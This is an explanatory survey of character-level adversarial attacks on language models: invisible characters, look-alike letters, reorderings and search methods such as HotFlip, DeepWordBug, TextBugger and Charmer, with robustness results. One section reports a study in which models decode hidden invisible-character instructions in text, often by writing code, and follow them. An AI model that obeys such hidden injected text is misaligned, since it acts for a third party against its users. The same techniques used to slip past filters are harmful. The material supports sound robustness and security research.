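| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's classifier | 250 toxic comments | performance fell by up to 75% |
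| Detecting toxic comments | Google's Perspective | 50 toxic comments | detection got worse |
| Judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | RoBERTa | 100 sentence pairs | attacker's chosen label in up to 80.0% of attempts |
| Finding names | BERT | 500 entries | chosen label in up to 90.2% of attempts |
| Recognising emotions | DistilBERT | 500 entries | chosen label in up to 79.2% of attempts |

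The percentages in the last three rows are for five edits and the most effective class. They may overstate the effect of the edits, because the attempts covered every possible label, including the one the model would have given anyway. With three labels, a third of the attempts on RoBERTa would succeed without any edit. If all of those succeeded, the edits produced the chosen wrong label in about 70% of the remaining attempts, not 80%. For the six emotions, the same calculation gives about 75%. The criterion for names was lenient, because a single token with the chosen label counted as success.

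One edit significantly lowered RoBERTa's accuracy in a separate test on 500 inputs, where any wrong answer counted as a success. Three edits made most of the vulnerable models practically useless. With ten edits, the invisible attacks on RoBERTa were about as successful as five earlier methods that change the text visibly. When the attacker couldn't see the model's scores, the highest success rate for a chosen label fell only from 80.0% to 79.6%.

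The search may not have been essential either. Boucher reports that when the researchers made examples by hand, the first or second random attempt usually worked, especially against classifiers. However, a search does find the words that matter. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same method on a system that checks claims against evidence, to lower its score for the right answer. The edits often fell on names and main verbs, and hiding these words also disrupted the system's search for evidence.

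Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or on the models for names and emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that either the models were trained on text containing these characters or their tokenizers discarded them. If a tokenizer discards an invisible character, the text's bytes change but its tokens don't, so the model receives the same input. Discarding characters would not help against reorderings and deletions, because removing an override leaves the letters in the wrong order and removing a backspace leaves the extra letter in place. This is consistent with both kinds of edit still working on the same three models.

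Boucher later tested the edits on search engines and on two early chatbots, Bing's, which used GPT-4, and Google's Bard. Given a normal query, Google's search engine found none of the pages with zero-width spaces between their letters, but it found at least 98% of those with zero-width joiners or non-joiners instead. All three characters are invisible to a reader, so Google must have been handling them individually.

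To test the chatbots, he edited the titles of encyclopedia articles and compared the web sources that each bot cited for the edited and unedited versions. Replacing every letter with a look-alike raised the share of missing sources by 93 percentage points for Bing and 100 for Bard, relative to a control without edits. Storing the whole title backwards raised it by 100 points for both. Zero-width characters and deletions throughout the title raised it by only 18 to 40 points. These edits were far heavier than the five in the earlier experiments, and a different source isn't necessarily a worse one. But the results suggest that GPT-4 could already handle invisible characters much better than look-alike letters.

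### Invisible characters that carry a message

In all these experiments the invisible characters have no meaning, and the attack succeeds if they disrupt the model's reading of the visible words. The same characters can also encode text. By assigning a sequence of them to each letter, a sender can write a whole sentence that no human reader sees, for instance in a web page or an email that an AI assistant will later process. The visible words may reach the model almost undamaged, and the attack succeeds only if the model decodes the hidden sentence and follows it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model was only supposed to read.

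In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often models do this. He wrote 30 trivia questions and gave each a visible correct answer and a different hidden one. He tested each question with two encodings of the hidden message and four variants of the surrounding instructions, plus a control without a message, for a total of 270 test cases. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 graded outputs. A model "complied" if its output contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

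| Model | Compliance without tools | Compliance with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The "tool" was the ability to write and run Python code. Models have difficulty decoding a long string of invisible characters without running code, but a short program can do it easily, and the models that complied had usually written one.

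These rates average over very different conditions, so they look more alarming than they are. In most tests the instructions mentioned that a hidden message was present, and in many they also explained how to decode it. Without such hints, compliance was at most 1.1% when the models had no tools and between 0 and 11% when they did. With both hints and tools, it reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations. Graves therefore treats the results with hints as a measure of what the models can decode. An attacker who controls only a web page usually can't give the model hints, so the results without hints are a better guide to that risk. An attacker who can also influence the model's instructions, for example through a tool description, is in a stronger position.

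The providers' models differed in which encoding they could read. Given tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed 69 to 70% of the messages in one encoding and almost none in the other. Claude Opus 4 followed 48 to 68% in the first encoding and 100% in the second. Graves suspects differences in the tokenizers or the training data but did not inspect either. The results come from a single independent researcher, who graded the answers with an automatic comparison of words. On questions with no hidden message, this method counted only 62 to 90% of the answers as correct, partly because it misjudged long ones.

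As models improve, they may become less easily disrupted by invisible characters added as noise but more vulnerable to those that encode a message, because they can recognise the pattern and write a program to decode it. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the five models, complied least.

### Two encodings of one accented letter

Boucher's four classes don't include switching between different encodings of the same character, a change that is invisible and often accidental. Like "ä", the "é" in "café" has two encodings: C3 A9 for the single code point, and 65 CC 81 for a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. Letters with two marks have more, such as the Vietnamese "ệ", which has five. These range from a single code point of three bytes to an "e" followed by two separate marks in either order, which takes five bytes.

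Text with separately stored accents also arises without an attacker, for example in file names from older Apple file systems. Most text on the web uses the single code point for "é", so a tokenizer with some French in its training data has probably merged its bytes, C3 and A9, into one token. If the accent in "café" is stored separately, the tokenizer may produce the tokens for "cafe" followed by one or two for the accent. This sequence is unusual, but the base letter remains recognisable, unlike when a Cyrillic look-alike replaces it. The edit has no effect on a system that normalizes text before tokenizing it.

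### Malformed and incomplete bytes

The edits described so far all produce valid text, but a byte-level edit can also produce invalid UTF-8. For example, the Cyrillic "а" is encoded as two bytes, D0 and B0. A program that cuts a text after a fixed number of bytes may keep D0 and drop B0, and D0 alone doesn't encode any character.

A byte-level tokenizer could process an isolated D0 byte, since its vocabulary includes all 256 bytes. But such bytes seldom reach the tokenizer of a hosted model. Commercial services usually receive prompts in JSON, a text format that must be encoded in UTF-8 when systems exchange it. The server decodes the request into code points before the tokenizer starts, and a decoder that meets an isolated D0 normally either rejects the request with an error message or substitutes U+FFFD, the replacement character, which many fonts draw as a question mark in a black diamond.

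Either way, the malformed bytes never reach the model. After a substitution, the model instead receives the valid character U+FFFD (bytes EF BF BD), so the edit becomes an ordinary, visible replacement of one character. Many different malformed sequences produce this same character.

However, people who run a model on their own computer can feed it any sequence of bytes or token numbers. A faulty decoder may also accept sequences that the standard forbids. Boucher and colleagues concentrated on edits that work when every program follows the Unicode standard correctly, rather than on such software faults.

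### The edits side by side

The token counts again assume a tokenizer that has learned only "pay" and "pal".

| Edit to "paypal" | What a reader sees | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | paypal | 6 | 2 |
| two neighbouring letters swapped | payapl | the same 6, reordered | 4 |
| all letters reversed | lapyap | the same 6, reordered | 6 |
| one Cyrillic look-alike | paypal, in most fonts | 7 | 5 |
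| bold mathematical letters | paypal in bold | 24 | 24 |
| zero-width space between "pay" and "pal" | paypal | 9 | 5, with both halves intact |
| zero-width space after the first p | paypal | 9 | 7, with only "pal" intact |
| letters stored backwards between direction controls | paypal | 12 | 12 |
| an extra x and a backspace | paypal, or traces of the edit | 8 | 4, including the x |
| accent stored separately (in "é") | é | 3 instead of 2 | depends on the tokenizer's merges |
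| Cyrillic look-alike without its second byte | a replacement character, or an error message | 6, or 8 after replacement | 6 after replacement, none if the service rejects the text |

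## Random errors and deliberately chosen edits

VIPER, the program in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, replaced characters at random, whereas Boucher and colleagues searched for the edits that did the most harm. These approaches measure different properties, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Average-case robustness is how well a model does under randomly drawn edits. Worst-case robustness is how well it does under the most damaging edit within a stated limit. Let T(x) be the set of edited texts that a study allows for a text x, such as every text one typo away. If y is the correct answer, the two scores for x are:

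- average case: the share of texts x′ in T(x) for which f(x′) = y
- worst case: 1 if f(x′) = y for every x′ in T(x), and 0 otherwise.

A study then averages the scores over all its texts. Suppose two classifiers each label the same 100 sentences correctly, and every sentence has 300 possible typos:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a harmful typo | 95 | 10 |
| Harmful typos in each of those sentences | 3 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
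| Harmful typos in total | 285 of 30,000 | 1,500 of 30,000 |
| Accuracy under a random typo | 99.05% | 95% |
| Accuracy under the worst typo | 5% | 90% |

Classifier A is still correct after 99% of random typos, but an attacker who chooses the typo can make it fail on 95 of the 100 sentences. Classifier B makes about five times as many errors under random typos, but they are concentrated in ten sentences, so an attacker can rarely make it fail on the other 90.

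Average-case robustness is easy to estimate, because a modest random sample of typos gives nearly the same result as the full set. A sample is much less useful for the worst case. For one of A's vulnerable sentences, a random sample of ten typos would miss all three harmful ones about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore search for damaging edits instead. Finding one proves that the model is vulnerable on that text, but a weak search can miss edits that exist, so an attack success rate is a lower bound on the share of texts that have a damaging edit.

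### Estimating a swap from the gradient

The most direct search would run the model on every possible edit. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a shortcut for models that process text one character at a time. Such a model receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Replacing "a" with "b" moves the 1 from the position for "a" to the position for "b".

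The search needs a loss J, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient gives the rate at which J would change with each entry of each list. From these rates HotFlip estimates the effect of replacing a with b at a given position:

change in J ≈ (rate for b) − (rate for a)

If the rates at the last letter of "mood" were 0.2 for d, 0.3 for t and 1.7 for P, replacing d with P would raise the loss by an estimated 1.5, and replacing it with t would raise it by 0.1. One forward pass and one backward pass (the calculation that produces the gradient) give the rates for every character at every position, so HotFlip can rank all the replacements at once. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of replacements, because every later letter moves by one place.

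To make several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the b most promising edited texts, computes new gradients for each, extends them by one edit, and repeats. Making r edits takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes, so a beam of 10 and five edits take about 50 of each. With the same beam and number of edits, testing every replacement in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 96 would take about 960,000 forward passes.

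Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a character-level classifier that sorted news items into four topics. In one item about the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" turned a 57% prediction of "World" into a 95% prediction of "Sci/Tech". When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of items, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When success required 50% confidence, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. Trying random characters without using gradients was much less effective. The edits hardly changed the meaning for human labellers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original items and 85.71% on the edited ones.

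This method requires the model's weights, and the model must take each letter as a separate input. If the model takes tokens instead, changing one letter may replace one token with three, and the gradient for the original token doesn't directly give the effect of that change.

### Finding the important words first

Another way to shorten the search is to find the words that determine the answer, then misspell those. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, did this with a program called DeepWordBug, which needs the model's scores but not its weights. They compared several ways to measure a word's importance. For "wonderful" in "a wonderful film", where F is the score for the predicted label, three of them are:

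- replacement: F("a wonderful film") − F("a [unknown] film")
- head: F("a wonderful") − F("a")
- tail: F("wonderful film") − F("film").

A fourth measure combines the head and tail scores. DeepWordBug ranks the words, then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts a letter in each of the top ones. Picking the letter at random is good enough against a model with a whole-word vocabulary, because nearly any misspelling turns the word into the same "unknown" token and only the choice of word matters.

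To isolate the effect of choosing which words to edit, the researchers included a random baseline with the same kinds of misspelling and the same limit of 30 character edits. Across eight data sets, random edits reduced a word-level classifier's accuracy by an average of 6.82% relative to its original accuracy, while edits to words with high tail scores reduced it by 68.05%. For a character-level classifier, the average relative reductions were 10.97% with random edits and 48.58% with edits chosen by the replacement score.

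Thirty edits is a generous limit for short texts. The news items in one data set averaged about 41 words, so DeepWordBug could misspell nearly three quarters of the words in an average item, which few readers would overlook. Surprisingly, random edits under the same limit lowered accuracy on these items only from 90.5% to 89.3%. But on a collection of spam and ordinary emails, they reduced the word-level classifier's accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%.

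TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, developed later that year, also compares different misspellings of each important word. If it has the weights, it ranks words by gradient. Otherwise it first looks for the sentences that contribute most to the answer, then deletes each word in them in turn and records how far the score falls. For each important word it tries five changes:

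1. insert a space
2. delete a letter
3. swap two neighbouring letters
4. replace a letter with a similar-looking one or a neighbour on the keyboard
5. replace the whole word with one of similar meaning.

TextBugger keeps the change that lowers the score most, then moves to the next word. It stops when the label changes or when an embedding measure shows that the text differs too much from the original. Because the fifth option isn't a character-level edit, TextBugger's results don't measure character-level edits alone.

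Li and colleagues attacked three classifiers on two sets of film reviews. Changing 10% of the words at random succeeded on 0.8 to 2.7% of the reviews. Their attack, TextBugger, succeeded on 80.2 to 95.2% while changing 4.2 to 10.2% of the words. They also tested it, without access to the weights, on ten sentiment services and models from outside the research group. On the longer reviews, it succeeded against these 65.7 to 100% of the time, and attacking Amazon's service took 4.61 seconds per review.

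### Charmer's search, step by step

Scoring whole words can miss the most damaging position within a word, or between two words. Charmer, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores single character positions instead. It needs the model's scores but no gradients, so it also works on models that read tokens. Its loss is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct one:

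L(f(S), y) = max over ŷ ≠ y of f(S)_ŷ − f(S)_y

Here S is the text, y is the correct label and ŷ is any other label. The loss is negative when the correct label has the highest score and positive when a wrong label does.

In this example, which uses made-up scores, the sentence "a wonderful film" scores 0.95 for "positive" and 0.05 for "negative". The loss is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. The sentence has 33 places to edit, made up of its 16 characters and the 17 empty slots around them. The alphabet is the 26 lowercase letters and the space.

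Charmer first tests every place with a space. It puts a space in an empty slot, overwrites a letter with one, or deletes a space that is already there. These are six of the 33 results:

| Edit | Text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| delete the first space | awonderful film | −0.82 |
| insert a space after the r | a wonder ful film | −0.58 |
| overwrite the f of "wonderful" | a wonder ul film | −0.47 |
| overwrite the u | a wonderf l film | −0.41 |
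| insert a space after the i of "film" | a wonderful fi lm | −0.88 |
| overwrite the i of "film" | a wonderful f lm | −0.86 |

Charmer keeps the n places with the highest loss. With n = 2, these are the f and the u of "wonderful". It then tries all 27 characters and a deletion at each place, which makes 56 texts. If "a wonderfil film" has the highest loss, −0.15, the model still answers "positive", but by a much smaller margin.

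Charmer keeps this edit and retests all 33 places in the new text, because the first edit may have changed which ones matter. This time, deleting the e raises the loss the most. A reader can still recognise the word in "A wondrfil film", but the loss is now 0.20, so the model answers "negative" and the search stops after two edits.

For a text of |S| characters and an alphabet of |Γ|, each round takes this many runs of the model:

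(2|S| + 1) + n(|Γ| + 1)

In the example this is 33 + 56 = 89 runs per round, or 178 in total. Trying every character at every place would take 33 × 28 = 924 runs for the first edit alone. The method saves more runs on real data. Sentences in SST-2, the film-review data set, have about 214 places on average, and the alphabet has 55 characters. With n = 20, the researchers' setting, a round takes about 1,330 runs for a sentence of average length, instead of nearly 12,000.

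The shortcuts can miss damaging edits. A place where a space has little effect may still be sensitive to some other character. The search is also greedy. It takes the best edit in each round and never undoes it, so it can overlook two edits that are harmless separately but damaging together. To check the first shortcut, Abad Rocamora and colleagues varied n from 1 to 70 on SST-2 with one edit allowed. The success rate rose only slowly beyond n = 20. Testing the places first worked much better than picking n places at random for every value of n, and added only about a quarter of a second per sentence.

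### Charmer against other character-level methods

The same researchers ran Charmer and earlier methods on a version of BERT trained to classify the sentences in SST-2. An attack succeeded if it changed the label, and the success rate appears to be the share of successes among sentences that BERT had classified correctly before any edit.

| Method | Success rate | Average edit distance | Seconds per sentence |
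|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 1.75 |
| CWBA | 72.92% | 8.55 | 33.81 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.22 |
| Pruthi's search | 90.94% | 2.22 | 4.86 |
| Charmer-Fast (n = 1) | 100% | 1.74 | 0.34 |
| Charmer (n = 20) | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 |

CWBA is a token-based search with a limit on edit distance. Pruthi's 2019 search repeatedly makes the most damaging single-character change it can find. Charmer could make up to ten edits but usually needed one or two. In what appears to be a separate test limited to one edit, it still succeeded on 64.02% of the sentences. BERT classified 92.43% of the unedited sentences correctly, so a single-character edit was enough to cause an error in well over half of all the sentences.

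Charmer's lead was larger on longer texts. On news items, it succeeded 98.51% of the time with an average of 3.68 edits, while DeepWordBug succeeded 60.51% of the time with an average of 11.75. The other methods ran with their default settings, so part of the difference may come from different limits on the attacks. Still, Charmer's higher success rate with fewer edits is strong evidence that its search is effective.

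The researchers also attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B. They placed each sentence in a prompt that asked for a label and used the model's probability for each possible label as that label's score. Because running the model took a lot of computation, they used the fast version of the attack and tested only positions within the tokens that seemed most important. This version succeeded on 95.47% of SST-2 sentences, with 2.55 edits on average. DeepWordBug succeeded on 50.82% with 5.24 edits, and TextBugger on 41.89% with 8.99.

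These 2024 results are for models that were already old, BERT from 2018 and Llama 2 from 2023. They show that character-level search could defeat both an early language model and a small chat model on simple classification, but they don't measure how often it would defeat a model from 2026. Attacking a commercial chat model this way would also be harder, because the search needs a score for every candidate and many services return only text.

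### Random and chosen typos on the same language models

Chat models mostly write answers instead of choosing labels. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, tested whether random and deliberately chosen typos also differ in their effects when models solve problems step by step. They allowed only four common typing errors: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, omitting a letter and adding a space.

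Their search uses gradients to find the most influential words in a question. It then creates a batch of randomly misspelled versions of these words and keeps the one that most raises the probability of a fixed reply, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." This repeats for each further typo. The baseline picks both the words and the typos at random. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four typos had these effects on accuracy:

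| Model | No typos | Random typos | Chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9% | 40.3% | 29.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% | 37.4% | 26.4% |

Random typos had almost no effect on Gemma-7B and Vicuna-33B, but deliberately chosen typos lowered their scores by 10.1 and 11.8 percentage points, respectively. The worst-case drop is probably larger, because the search tried only some of the possible typos and was designed to produce a refusal rather than a wrong answer. For Vicuna-33B, the researchers reused typos they had found with Mistral-7B instead of running a new search.

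Gan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a sample of 100 problems, using typos chosen to harm Mistral-7B. Four typos lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 88% to 84%, and eight lowered it to 81%. They conclude that typos have a negligible effect on a model whose comprehension is close to a human's. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that most typos harmful to Mistral-7B don't harm GPT-4. Typos chosen for GPT-4 could have lowered its accuracy further.

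Even recent comparisons use older models. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compared random and deliberately chosen replacements on four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two small Qwen2.5 models (2024). It replaced whole tokens rather than characters. For the chosen edits, a program picked positions at random, used a HotFlip-style gradient to shortlist 50 substitutes for each, and ran the model to find the one that raised the loss most. For the random edits, it put random tokens at the same positions.

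The loss here measures how poorly the model predicts each token of the text, on average. For the smallest GPT-2, it was about 3.92 on clean text. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, it rose to 4.81 for random substitutes and 5.38 for chosen ones, an increase about 1.6 times as large. Chosen tokens also raised the loss more in all five other models. The gap between random and chosen edits is much smaller than for TextBugger or DeepWordBug, but the experiment was different. The positions were random in both conditions, and a loss averaged over a whole passage changes more gradually than a label, which can flip because of one word. The result shows that the choice of substitute matters even when positions are random. It does not show how well the large models of 2025 and 2026 withstand the worst character-level edits.

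### Why studies reach opposite verdicts

Most random typos fall on words that hardly affect the answer. In "a wonderful film", a random typo may hit "a" or "film", while a search for damaging typos soon finds "wonderful". In the example of classifiers A and B, A would therefore look better in a study of random typos and B in a study of chosen ones. Both results would be correct, because the first study measures robustness to accidental errors and the second measures robustness to deliberate edits.

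The design of a study of random typos also affects its result. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), which compares methods of training language models, uses four kinds of random typo at five levels of severity. Every model receives the same misspelled texts. This makes the comparison fair, but the typos can't target any particular model's weak points, so the paper distinguishes its test from an attack optimized for each model. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) inserted random one-character errors into legal questions, in one example a typo every four words. Accuracy generally fell, but by uneven amounts, and the early results suggest that typos may change the ranking of models. A claim that a model is robust to random typos is therefore clear only if the study states which typos it used and how many.

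Two studies of deliberately chosen edits can also disagree if one uses a weaker search. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that, on the question-and-answer data set QNLI, Pruthi's search succeeded against BERT 17.70% of the time, while Charmer succeeded 97.68% of the time. BERT would have looked fairly robust if only Pruthi's search had been tested. Any other model that has withstood only one kind of attack may also be less robust than it looks.

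Whether the average case or the worst case matters more depends on where the edits come from. For a help desk whose customers sometimes mistype, the average case gives the model's expected number of errors. Someone trying to get a message past a spam filter needs only one edit that works, so the worst case is more relevant.

An attacker who retries random typos can achieve the same result as one who chooses an edit deliberately. In a sentence on which classifier A is vulnerable, 3 of the 300 typos are harmful, so a single random typo succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who knows nothing about the model but can see each result and try again has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and 95% within 300. A limit of five attempts would reduce this to about 5%, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who had already found a harmful typo on a private copy of the model.

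## How much current language models are affected

BERT and Llama 2 usually failed after one to three well-chosen character edits. Newer models can solve many problems in which every long word is scrambled, but a model that handles one kind of edit well may fail almost completely on another. Zhuo and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, testing eleven models in a paper last revised in February 2026. They placed their edits at random, so their results describe average-case robustness.

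### Damaged mathematics problems

The problems come from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset that Gan and colleagues also used. Zhuo and colleagues edited only the problems, not the instruction before each one. The instruction told the model to put its answer, a whole number, in a marked box. An answer in any other format, such as 10,000 with a comma, counted as wrong. The instruction was in English for the Llama models and in Chinese for the others, although all the problems were in English.

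The researchers used three kinds of edit:

- **Typos.** Each chosen word received four edits, one after another: a deleted letter, a letter replaced by a similar-looking or neighbouring one, a swap of two adjacent letters, and an inserted random letter.
- **Shuffling.** The letters of each chosen word went into a random order, including the first and last.
- **Invisible characters.** One, two or three variation selectors followed every visible character, spaces included. The program drew them at random from all 256 that Unicode contains.

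Typos and shuffling could change only words of at least three letters with no digits or other symbols, so numbers written as digits stayed the same.

These are large amounts of noise. In one problem, a robe takes 2 blue bolts of fibre and half as many white ones, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. The original text has 80 letters and 22 words, 17 of which are eligible for typos. Adding typos to 30% of the eligible words takes about 20 edits, and adding them to all 17 takes 68. Inserting one invisible character after each visible one adds 104 characters, and inserting three adds 312.

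The table gives the accuracy of the larger models in percent. "With reasoning" means the model wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek-Reasoner is the reasoning mode of DeepSeek-V3.1, and DeepSeek-Chat is its non-reasoning mode.

| Model | No edits | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | All words shuffled | 1 invisible character | 3 invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
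| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 95.6–96.4 | 68.4 | 6.6 | 58.0 | 79.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6 | 61.6 | 2.7 | 38.4 | 57.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

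The test set has 1,319 problems, so a difference of two or three points may be due to chance. Most of the differences in the table are much larger.

DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only 4 points when the letters of every eligible word were shuffled, but almost 20 when 30% of the words contained typos. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the greater harm of typos to a loss of information. Shuffling keeps all of a word's letters, while four typos remove at least one and add others that don't belong, as when "world" becomes "w0adl".

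The lowest typo scores are hard to interpret. All the models scored 16% or less with typos in every eligible word. But after four edits, little may remain of a word like "and" or "how", so many of the wrong answers may be to questions that a person couldn't have worked out either. Zhuo and colleagues report no test with human readers. The results for invisible characters don't have this problem, because a reader sees the original text.

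Llama-3.1-70B, which is weak mainly against invisible characters, shows why a single robustness score would mislead. With one invisible character, it scored 10.0%, below the 15.1% of Qwen3-4B, a model with about a seventeenth as many parameters. Zhuo and colleagues describe the Llama models as generally less robust than the other two families. Yet with typos in 30% of words, Llama-3.1-70B scored 62.5%, clearly ahead of both Qwen3 models in the table when they answered without reasoning. The Chinese instructions could also have skewed the comparison between families in either direction.

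### Model size and reasoning

The Qwen3 family comes in eight sizes, which makes it possible to compare models with similar training. These results, again in percent, are all without reasoning:

| Qwen3 model | No edits | Typos in 30% of words | All words shuffled | 1 invisible character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.7B | 77.4 | 30.1 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 4B | 89.7–90.9 | 33.1 | 7.1 | 15.1 |
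| 8B | 93.2 | 45.9 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| 14B | 94.7 | 54.0 | 26.7 | 11.7 |
| 30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 43.4 |
| 32B | 95.8 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 53.6 |
| 235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 71.6 | 66.3 |

Models with 8B or more parameters score between 93 and 96% on clean problems, but between 14.0 and 71.6% on shuffled ones. An ordinary benchmark would show almost no difference between these models, although the largest is five times as accurate as the 8B model on shuffled text.

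Larger models tend to be more robust, but accuracy rises at every step up in size only with shuffling. Zhuo and colleagues nonetheless conclude that larger models are consistently more robust. The 14B model did worse than the 4B and 8B models with invisible characters, and the 235B model did worse than the 14B and 32B models with typos. One possible reason is that the 30B and 235B models use only about 3 billion and 22 billion of their parameters for each token, while the others use all of theirs. Total size may then overstate the computation available for working out a misspelled word, but two models that use only some of their parameters are too few to test this idea.

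Reasoning usually improved accuracy. With typos in 30% of words, it raised accuracy by 18 points for Qwen3-235B, 13 for Qwen3-30B and 6 for DeepSeek. The largest gain was for DeepSeek, from 32.8% to 70.6%, with three invisible characters after each visible one. Reasoning lets a model write out a repaired version of the problem before solving it, which may explain part of the gain.

But reasoning lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 71.6% to 58.0% when every eligible word was shuffled. With 70% of the words shuffled, reasoning still helped, raising accuracy from 76.0% to 88.2%. On fully shuffled problems, Qwen3-30B also scored slightly lower with reasoning, while DeepSeek scored 8 points higher. So reasoning does not reliably protect models from heavy noise, even within one family.

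### Varied noise and longer texts

Because most people who mistype a word make only one mistake in it, Zhuo and colleagues also tested each of their four kinds of typo separately. Deleting a letter did the most harm and inserting one did the least. No single kind lowered performance by more than 40%, even with one typo in every eligible word, whereas all four together made the problems almost unsolvable. Much of the damage in the main results therefore comes from putting several errors in the same word.

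The variety of invisible characters matters as well as their number. Qwen3-30B without reasoning solved 67.1% of the problems when the program inserted the same variation selector every time, but only 2.2% when the program drew from all 256 selectors. Both tests apparently used three selectors after each visible character. The model evidently ignores one repeated character much more easily than a constantly changing set, so a test that inserts only zero-width spaces could overstate a model's robustness to invisible text.

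A repeated visible character can reduce accuracy more than a repeated invisible one. With a capital A inserted after every character, the same model solved only 3.2% of the problems, partly because the tokenizer often merged the A with a neighbouring letter.

Invisible characters also did more damage in longer prompts. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade-game player in front of each problem. On clean text, the story hardly changed the accuracy of Qwen3-30B. With one invisible character after each visible one, however, accuracy fell from 43.4% without the story to 37.0% with a short version, 28.9% with a medium one and 5.2% with a long one. Typos did not become more harmful as the story got longer. With typos in 30% of the words, accuracy was about 10 points higher with a story than without one.

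These last figures may be unreliable because their table appears to contain misprints. It gives accuracy on clean problems with the medium story as 3.5%, presumably a misprint for 93.5%. It also shows accuracy on fully shuffled problems falling from 40.7% to about 1% with any story, although the paper's text describes the model as robust to shuffling in longer problems. If the trend for invisible characters is real, short mathematics problems understate the effect on emails, contracts and web pages, which are usually much longer.

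### Decorative letters

Bold or script Unicode text is much less damaged for a human reader than shuffled text, because every letter stays readable and in place. Language models can still do badly on it. In *TinyAttack*, Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu (2026) rewrote text in five Unicode styles like those people use on social media, and tested open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families and closed models from the Gemini and GPT families. Across all tasks, performance fell by 29 to 92% for the open models and by 6 to 88.5% for the closed ones.

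At the low end of the second range, at least one closed model was nearly unaffected on some task, and at the high end, another combination of model and task failed almost completely. The ranges don't show what is typical, and they overlap too much to establish a general advantage for closed models. But even the smallest loss for an open model was 29%, which is a lot for text that anyone can read.

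The contrast with shuffling is understandable, because shuffled text still consists of ordinary Latin letters, whereas decorative text replaces every one of them.

### Requests without a right answer

Many requests to a chat model, such as a request for film recommendations, have no single correct answer, so errors are harder to count than on mathematics problems. *PARSE*, a master's thesis (Lacalamita, 2026), measured how the spelling and grammar of such requests change what a model recommends.

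He wrote 200 requests for films, each with a name, a mood and some preferences, and sent them to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek LLM 7B. A separate instruction, which he left clean, told the model to return exactly ten titles. He then made six misspelled versions of each request:

- letters replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard
- adjacent letters swapped
- letters doubled
- letters deleted
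- spaces added or removed ("fi lm")
- the inner letters of every word of four or more letters shuffled ("featrue").

For the first five, the program selected 15% of the words and changed about 60% of the characters in each of those words. It also made 127 grammatical variants of each request by combining seven changes found in spoken English and various dialects, such as leaving out "is" or "the".

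A model may return different film lists for the same request, so Lacalamita first sent every unedited request ten times as a baseline for judging the effect of typos. Some randomness remained even with settings meant to minimise it. Two GPT-4o-mini lists for the same request shared about 9.5 of their ten titles on average, and the other two models were slightly more consistent. The films' average IMDb rating, out of ten, typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04 points between runs.

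| Model | Edit | Change in average film rating | Multiple of typical run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | spaces added or removed | +0.63 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | inner letters shuffled | +0.36 | 15 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | spaces added or removed | +0.33 | 8 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | inner letters shuffled | +0.23 | 6 |

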